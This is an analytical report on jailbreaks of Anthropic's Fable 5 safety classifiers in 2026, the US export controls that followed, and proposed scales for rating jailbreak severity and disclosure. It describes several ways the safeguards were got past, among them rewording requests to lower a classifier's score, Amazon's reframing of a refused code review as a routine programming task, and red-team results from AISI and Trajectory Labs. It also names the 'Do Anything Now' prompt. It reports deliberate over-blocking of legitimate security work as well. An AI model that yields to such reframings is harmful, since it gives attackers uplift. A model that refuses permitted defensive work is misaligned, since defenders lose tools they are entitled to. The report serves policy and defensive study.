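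Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that Fable 5's safety classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

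Mythos 5 is much better at hacking than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, describes a test in which models tried to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Fable 5's safeguards had to keep the public from using that extra ability.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100 for danger, and clearly harmful requests score 70 or more. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 up, an attacker who rewords a request so that its score falls from 80 to 60 gets an answer. If it blocks everything from 40 up, the same rewording fails, but honest users get no answer to requests that score between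 40 and 70.

Because of the margin, someone can bypass the classifier and still get only an answer that is probably harmless, for example by rewording a request so that its score falls from 50 to 35. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and distinguishes it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and from a universal jailbreak. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Claude model, so there were more harmless answers that users could get only by "jailbreaking" it. It would have had fewer jailbreaks if those answers had never been blocked.

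### What testers had found before the release

The classifiers caught nearly all undisguised hacking. In one test they flagged 407 of 410 runs, although on average only after 27 turns of work. The system card also reports several deliberate attempts to get past them:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks |
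| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, a private firm | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working attack on a Firefox weakness, and some simpler tasks |
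| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) says that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. This is consistent with AISI's results only because Anthropic's launch announcement defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. AISI's attack fell short of that because it could not reliably complete a long hacking task.

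But the attack worked on single questions in more than one area of hacking, and AISI was still improving it when Anthropic released the model. It might already have counted as universal under a looser definition, such as working across a wide range of forbidden requests. The launch announcement was more candid than the later statement, since it said that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time it took did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models.

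The launch announcement also cites more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing, without mentioning that most of this effort went into attacking Opus 4.8. The 2,000 failed submissions against Fable 5 are weaker evidence. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on the chance that a submission succeeds. At that rate, someone who made 500 submissions would have a 53% chance of at least one success. Bounty participants also could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or go back a step after a block, as a real attacker might.

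In the system card, Anthropic predicted that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it did not expect them to hold forever.

### Amazon's report and the directive

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first Glasswing partners. Soon after the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials and then with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

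Accounts differ on how this happened. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned it during a call already scheduled to discuss another subject. According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amazon was responding to a request from the administration. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

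The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both versions down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

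Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend. On Monday 15 June they met researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The talks ended with the controls still in place, WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

Mythos 5 returned first, when the Commerce Department cleared it on 26 June for a list of named organisations. Tech Policy Press reports that the clearance covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to actively look for security weaknesses and address them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

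### How serious was the jailbreak?

*The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, gives the most detailed public account of Amazon's paper. Moussouris runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and Anthropic had shared the paper with her. She writes that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it helped when the researchers made a related, routine programming request. The researchers then did several steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

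Anthropic agrees that the output was minor but concedes that the technique got past a safeguard. Fable 5 identified several flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

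Officials described a far worse problem to Fox Business. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports their claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos. People familiar with Amazon's concerns described a narrower problem to Axios. According to *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), they said the worry was that Fable 5 would write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams use these programs to understand and repair flaws, but a criminal could use one as the start of an attack.

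Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the output in Amazon's paper gave attackers no uplift. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a task that every model can solve cannot show whether a jailbroken Fable 5 has the skill of Mythos 5 or only that of Opus 4.8.

A harder test, such as ten independent attempts to use Amazon's technique on tasks like the Firefox ones, could have answered the question quickly. The chance of fewer than five successes would be below 0.1% if the technique unlocked the full ability of Mythos 5, and so would the chance of five or more if it unlocked only the ability of Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the only evidence it gives is the comparison on Amazon's own examples. Officials have published no test that supports their version either.

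The strongest public evidence for the officials' concern was already in the system card. Trajectory Labs had used a single strategy to attack Firefox with Opus 4.8, despite safeguards nearly the same as Fable 5's. Attacking Firefox is much closer to serious harm than finding known bugs. The work took an expert team days and was done on a different model, so it does not show that ordinary users could do the same with Fable 5. Still, the result makes it reasonable to worry about what a determined attacker could have achieved, even if Amazon's paper was a poor reason to withdraw the model.

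### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side in a post on X reported by Fortune (2026). He said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and had used the controls only as "a last resort".

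A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained a demand to take the model down but no details. Anthropic said in a statement that evening that it had so far received only verbal evidence from the government.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor and did not take the model down within 90 minutes, which an official who believed the finding was serious could easily describe as a refusal. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. That criticism is fair if officials had explained the problem. Anthropic would have lost little by pausing one product for a weekend while engineers from both sides examined the paper, and far less than it would lose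 from a worldwide ban. But 90 minutes is very little time to evaluate a threat that nobody has described, and the two sides had no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's paper more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, the government's own specialists rated them much higher than the officials who ordered the controls did.

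The 99% figure measures resistance to one known technique. In their retest of twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues showed that such figures are a poor guide to resistance against new attacks. The figure is therefore evidence that Anthropic fixed this vulnerability, but not that Fable 5 became much harder to jailbreak.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic has not said how many more, and the number matters because honest programmers far outnumber attackers. Suppose, using invented figures, that programmers send a million routine requests a day and attackers send 100 that use Amazon's technique. If the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the routine requests, it stops 99 malicious requests but also blocks 10,000 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if each malicious request might lead to an attack on a power station, but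 not if the attacker could get the same answer elsewhere.

An attacker whose request was blocked could often still get the same help, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's comparison. If Anthropic is right about how minor the jailbreak was, the repair took almost nothing away from attackers. It helped only if the technique could also have unlocked something that Opus 4.8 cannot do.

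Moussouris argued after the model's return that overcautious safeguards leave defenders with weaker tools while the bugs remain in their software. Anthropic partly accepts this criticism. In a later description of Fable 5's safeguards, it acknowledges that security professionals routinely do many of the things it blocks, such as trying to break into a client's network with permission. It expects to keep blocking these activities until it has better ways to restrict access to people it can trust. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic loosened the rules to allow some searching for vulnerabilities, which is close to what the Amazon researchers had to bypass Fable 5's safeguards to do.

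### The demand for a model nobody can jailbreak

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted during the June talks that Anthropic build safeguards for Fable 5 that no one could bypass. Many security experts replied that no developer knows how to do this. The theoretical results and broken defences described earlier in this report support the experts' view.

The size of the user base makes the demand even harder to meet. A safeguard that gave each jailbreak attempt a 1 in 10,000 chance of success would be excellent by current standards. But if 100,000 people each tried once, the chance that every attempt would fail is only about 0.005%. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. In its 12 June statement, it argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases by every leading developer.

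Officials may not have wanted Fable 5 to be impossible to jailbreak. Sacks's public account describes a request to fix one jailbreak. That request was reasonable, and Anthropic met it within three weeks. The controls also ended without anyone showing that the model was impossible to jailbreak, so if officials ever demanded that, they must have dropped the demand by 30 June.

A standard that a company could pass or fail would specify what an attacker must be unable to do with a given amount of effort. For example, it might require that a skilled team with a week of access be unable to get Fable 5 to complete attacks that Opus 4.8 cannot complete. Under such a rule, Amazon's finding would probably not have counted as a failure, but a finished version of AISI's attack might have.

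### Suspicions about China

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos. The claim comes from one unnamed person, who did not identify the group or explain how it got access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

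Other reporting makes a concern about foreign access more plausible. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Some reports identified the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

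The directive fits this explanation fairly well. It covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak because Anthropic had already lifted the hacking safeguards for them. It also restricted only foreign nationals, which makes sense if the worry was a foreign government but not if it was that any user could break the safeguards. None of this proves that the suspicions were correct. If they were the real reason for the controls, better safeguards on Fable 5 could not have prevented the restrictions.

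### An export licence for a chatbot

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which regulates exports of sensitive goods and technology, imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. Lawfare explains that it takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

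Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the letter covered a foreign engineer at Anthropic's own offices. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

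Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had this power. Lawfare called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raised the question of whether a company exports anything when a user abroad types a question and the model replies, since the model stays on the company's computers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter's legal basis was very weak and that the rules were never designed for publicly available AI systems. The controls might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, which courts have extended to published computer code.

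The power was also poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide because it could not check its users' nationality. If it had been able to, it could have complied by blocking foreign nationals, and American criminals could have kept using the jailbreak.

### Who checked the evidence, and when?

Amazon's researchers did the original work. A senior White House official told Politico that the NSA had verified it, according to We Got This Covered, and officials treated this as proof when they rejected Amodei's arguments. The NSA has the expertise to check a claim about hacking, but it was not a neutral judge if the Post is right that the agency already wanted export controls. "Verified" could also mean only that the technique worked, which Anthropic did not dispute, rather than that the output was dangerous.

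CAISI had worked with Anthropic before the launch, but its researchers did not discuss the jailbreak with the company until 15 June, three days after the order. The government has not published an assessment explaining what the jailbreak made possible, what other models could already do, or why this justified a ban. Outside experts therefore had to rely on Moussouris's description and Anthropic's tests.

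CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter that Monday asking the government to lift the controls. Most had not read Amazon's paper, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the model than of how serious the jailbreak was. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns motivated the order, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. The administration and Anthropic were already in a legal dispute over military use of the company's models. Sacks denied that the dispute had influenced the order.

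The episode led critics to speak of licensing. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, and that other companies' models were not yet at that level. One person familiar with the matter called this requirement a "de-facto licensing regime". There is no published test for whether a model has reached that level, and no published standard for how strong its safeguards must then be. A company could therefore need permission to release a model without knowing what it must do to get that permission.

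One argument for the administration's approach is that writing a standard takes years, as the EU has found, and an agency facing an urgent danger cannot wait for one. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this order did not come from a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. An emergency power could meet much of that objection if the agency had to give the company its evidence at once and publish its reasons soon afterwards.

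### Who can stop a release under US rules?

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), he had delayed an earlier version that would have set up voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases, and the slimmed-down order explicitly barred mandatory licensing. A failed safeguard test therefore cannot stop a release under the order. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had nonetheless made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. A source close to the company said Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times beforehand and nobody had objected.

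CAISI tests models and safeguards by agreement with the developers and cannot block a release. After the controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for the tests, and to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. These promises are voluntary. But CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June directive, so a bad test result could now reach an official who has shown that he is willing to take a model off the market.

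California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether their safeguards are adequate and use outside evaluators. They must also summarise the results when they release a new model. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

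SB 53 sets no minimum standard for safeguards, and it gives no official the power to approve or block a release. Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have been a reportable incident, because the Act's definition mostly requires actual harm. California would have had a stronger case against a company that promised a safeguard test in its framework and then skipped it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a safeguard test could have decided whether a release was legal. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's. Companies will have to publish and follow a safety framework and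 report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee them but will not license models.

Congress had much stronger proposals before it in the autumn of 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Safeguard tests would matter little for the banned systems, because the ban depends on a system's traits rather than on how well its developer safeguards it.

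Anthropic circulated a rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A safeguard test could be central evidence in such a case, and the developer could respond to it. On the public evidence, Amazon's paper would have had little chance of meeting that standard. A court might also take longer than 90 minutes to decide, which would be a serious drawback if the next jailbreak did give the public the abilities of Mythos.

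## Proposals for rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and US officials spent much of June 2026 disagreeing about how serious one jailbreak was, with no common scale for comparing their views. A report that a safeguard failed doesn't show how much harm could follow, which depends on what the attacker gained, what they could have got elsewhere and how many other people can repeat the method.

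For nearly two decades, software security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws from 0 to 10, so that a supplier, its customers and a regulator can discuss severity in the same terms. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* explains that FIRST, a US non-profit, owns the system, and that the current version covers both how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and the impact of doing so. Intigriti, which runs bug bounties, thinks CVSS still suits many AI security findings but fits AI safety less well.

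On 30 June Anthropic outlined a similar system for jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Glasswing partners including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose finding had started the dispute. A fuller draft followed in July.

### Four scores and a total

Anthropic calls the draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scorer rates each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
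|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a big speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many attack tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
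| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Capability gain concerns hacking skill, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models. If a jailbreak takes a prompting specialist a week to operate but then produces attacks that experienced hackers could not write, it scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a model reports twenty flaws and only one is real, an attacker who needs an expert to identify the real one gains less.

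Two rules modify the total. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however public or easy it is. The scorer may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another.

The first rule avoids a problem with an older score from the bug bounty programme 0DIN. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that gives 40% of the weight to how many models and vendors a technique affects, 30% to how many subjects it works on and 30% to how dangerous the output is. A technique that worked on every model and subject but produced nothing dangerous could score 7, but it would score zero on the CJS scale. (0DIN also tests the output separately, and such a technique would probably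 fail that test before earning a bounty.) However, 0DIN's score counts whether the same technique also works on other companies' models, which the CJS axes leave out.

### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in the very widely used logging tool Log4j that let attackers take control of servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find the flaw.

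Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the vulnerability in December 2021, so a jailbreak that found it then would have provided a large capability gain. Every scanner detects it today, so an attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking a model to find it, and the level drops to CJS-0 even though the model has done the same thing.

The scores and bands in this example and the next are invented for illustration and are simpler than Anthropic's rubric. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, and that totals of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 high and 13 to 16 critical. If the jailbreak reveals only Log4Shell, its scores in 2021 might be 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 3 for ease and 1 for discoverability, for a total of 8, which is medium.

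That level is too low for a way into a large share of the world's servers. A scorer could raise it, because Anthropic lists a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to do so. But the correct answer would then come from the scorer's judgement, with little contribution from the arithmetic. The present-day case needs no judgement, because a capability gain of zero ends the scoring.

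### Scoring Amazon's finding

With the same invented bands, the two accounts of Amazon's finding come out like this:

| | Anthropic's account | The account officials gave Fox Business |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models produced the same output | 4: it opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos |
| Breadth | Not scored | 4: it worked for every kind of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 2: a guess |
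| Discoverability | Not scored | 2: six companies had found it, but it was not public |
| Total | 0 | 12 |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 (high) |

If the guess for ease were 3 instead of 2, the officials' version would be critical.

A shared scale would have shown that the disagreement was mostly about capability gain, though not which account was true. People can test capability gain, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was part of such a test, but a fair score would also need results on tasks harder than Amazon's.

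An agreed scale would also have made the 90-minute deadline slightly less unreasonable. An official could have told Anthropic by phone that the government rated the finding CJS-3 because of its capability gain, and Anthropic would have known what it had to disprove.

### A version for governments

Ben Hayum of CNAS published a separate proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four ratings. "Universality" measures whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field or many across several fields. "Depth" measures whether it keeps working for only a single exchange, through a longer conversation or through a long task in which the model acts as an agent. "Unlocks" measures how much more dangerous the resulting content is than what people can already get. "Diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the method.

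Hayum's ratings for unlocks and diffusion correspond closely to capability gain and discoverability on the CJS scale. Depth is a useful addition that the CJS scale lacks. AISI's progress against Fable 5, from single questions to parts of longer attacks, would appear on Hayum's scheme as a change in depth, whereas the CJS scale would have to express it through capability gain or breadth. Hayum's scheme has no equivalent of the CJS scale's separate rating for how much skill it takes to use a jailbreak once someone has the recipe.

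Hayum's example of a universal jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", a prompt that people added to their requests in the early days of ChatGPT to get answers about hacking, weapons or sex. It would rate very high on universality and diffusion but probably low on unlocks, because the models of the time could provide little information that would help someone do serious harm. Hayum does not combine his ratings into one number, so a reader would see both the high ratings and the low one.

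The larger difference is who does the work. Under Hayum's plan, CAISI and the NSA would run a permanent process for jailbreak reports:

1. Receive the report and reproduce the attack and its variants.
2. Try the attack on other companies' models.
3. Rate its severity and share the findings across the government.
4. Authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk.

The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. The second step could have settled much of the June dispute, because it would have given officials their own version of Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

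The government would then match its response to the risk. It could ask the developer to fix the one jailbreak, strengthen the safeguards more broadly, restrict access to users with verified identities or, in the most severe cases, end public access. It could also help likely victims strengthen their own defences. The June controls led to an end to public access because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. If a government wants to be able to use the intermediate options, developers need to build identity checks before an emergency.

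Hayum doesn't specify which ratings should lead to which responses, so officials could rate a jailbreak carefully and still choose the response they already wanted.

### Can the four scores be added?

Adding scores for such different things looks arbitrary, but there is a case for it. Suppose the risk from a jailbreak, $R$, is roughly the product of four quantities: the extra harm per task ($G$), the number of tasks it works on ($B$), the share of people with the recipe who can make it work ($W$) and the number of people who get the recipe ($D$). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

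$$\log R=\log G+\log B+\log W+\log D$$

If each score is the logarithm of its quantity, adding scores is the right way to combine them. This fits Anthropic's intention that levels rise exponentially. It also explains why capability gain needs a special rule. When $G$ is zero, the whole product is zero, but zero has no finite logarithm, so no ordinary score could represent it.

Total scores rank jailbreaks correctly by risk only if one point multiplies risk by the same amount on every axis. Suppose a point of capability gain multiplies risk by ten and a point on any other axis only doubles it. A jailbreak that scores 4 on capability gain and 2, 1 and 1 on the other axes has a total of 8, and one that scores 1 on capability gain and 2, 2 and 4 on the others has a total of 9. The second ranks higher, but the first is more than 60 times as dangerous.

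The rule that lets scorers raise a level partly answers this objection. Scorers can raise the first jailbreak's level, but they can't correct the second's if it is too high, because the rule doesn't let them lower a level. That bias is deliberate and probably right for a scale meant to prompt repairs. It would be more troubling if a government used the level to decide whether to take a product off the market. Publishing the four scores next to the level would help in either case.

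### The rising baseline

Log4Shell also illustrates a serious objection to the scale. The scale rates a jailbreak against the tools that exist at the time, and those tools keep improving. If each new model, once jailbroken, raised an attacker's chance of success by three percentage points over the best existing tool, every jailbreak might be rated low. After ten such releases, the attacker's chance would have risen by 30 points without anyone recording a serious failure. The *International AI Safety Report* raised the same worry about the marginal risk of open-weight models.

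Anthropic's June outline counts other, weaker AI models among the existing tools. A company that releases a capable model with poor safeguards could therefore lower the severity scores of jailbreaks of its competitors' well-defended models, because those jailbreaks would add less to what people can already do.

Still, the moving baseline is right for deciding how to respond when a jailbreak is reported. Withdrawing a model does little good if attackers can get the same help from three others. A second score could track the gradual rise in risk by comparing each jailbreak with a fixed set of tools, such as those available in January 2026. A regulator could then see both how much the jailbreak added and how much the help available across the market had grown since that date.

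### What CVSS got wrong

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the idea of a common scale but warns against repeating the history of CVSS. For years, US federal agencies and many companies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first. The scores described how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone was exploiting it or whether the affected machine was reachable from the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

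Other systems have replaced CVSS for some purposes. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and according to Resilient Cyber it can cover the same risk as CVSS-based strategies with an eighth of the work. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision framework that also considers exploitation, exposure and whether an attack can be automated.

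The CJS scale is better than CVSS in one respect, because two of its four axes concern how soon a jailbreak could lead to real attacks. But none of the axes records whether anyone is already using the jailbreak. Anthropic's June post does give active use against power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class, which the company promises to start mitigating as soon as it confirms the severity.

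The scale also doesn't account for where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak would get the same score in a customer service chatbot as in an agent that can change a company's live systems, where it could do far more damage. Customers would have to adjust the score for their own deployments, and most never did so with CVSS.

Some of these objections arguably apply less to hosted models. CVSS failed mainly when thousands of organisations used it to rank long lists of flaws that each had to repair in its own systems. The developer of a hosted model can repair a classifier once for every customer, so it has a shorter list and needs less information about each customer to decide which flaws to repair first. This doesn't hold for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair the copies that other people run.

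### Jailbreaks outside computer security

The CJS scale covers only hacking, and some of its rules would work badly in other areas. For example, a technique that reveals a single software flaw scores zero for breadth, which is usually fair because the owner can patch the flaw. A technique that revealed a single workable recipe for a biological weapon would also score zero, even though no similar fix would protect the victims.

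Capability gain is also harder to measure in biology. A tester can run a piece of attack code on a dedicated computer and see whether it works. Nobody can responsibly do the equivalent with a pathogen, so the score would depend on expert opinion or on small studies of novices, such as Anthropic's trial with 24 people. 0DIN checks the text of an answer for specific technical content, and its tests include one on anthrax. This method is repeatable, but it doesn't measure whether the reader could have found the same content in a library.

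Hayum's ratings are general enough to cover all these fields, but a biologist and a hacker rating "how dangerous the content is" would each have to decide what counts as severe.

### Who assigns the score?

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model could get a flattering result on any of these scales. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testers. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. They support the CJS scale and want other companies to join in and extend it to other catastrophic risks.

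The rule against lowering a level is weak protection because a company that wants a low level can give low scores from the start, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. A published rubric helps because an outsider who knows about the jailbreak can score it again and ask why the scores differ. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose adding an appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include the decision in published statistics.

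Scoring discoverability gives companies an incentive to keep researchers quiet. A jailbreak scores zero on this axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which holds down its severity level. The low score may be accurate for a while, since fewer people know the method, but a criminal may have found the same method independently even if the researcher stays silent.

### Reporting a jailbreak

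A severity scale is of little use if jailbreak reports never reach anyone who can apply it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to be accepted before they could take part. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement and could not discuss their work with outsiders without permission. The company graded their work against a rubric they could not see. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed.

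Anthropic's newer programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open than its older one. Anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies, but the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure after the June withdrawal rather than to a difference in risk.

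Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a bounty is the wrong tool, and that users can report bad answers inside the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found that they could report a particular answer but not describe a jailbreak method. They also dispute that repairs must be slow, since some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to the email address SpaceXAI provided about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

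Researchers also take a legal risk, because looking for forbidden answers breaks the developers' terms of use. Security researchers often have a "safe harbour", a promise that a company will not pursue people who test its systems in good faith, but it may not cover jailbreaks if the company has excluded them from the programme. Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak may therefore decide it is safest to tell nobody. Others publish on social media, where an attacker can copy the method before the developer fixes the flaw.

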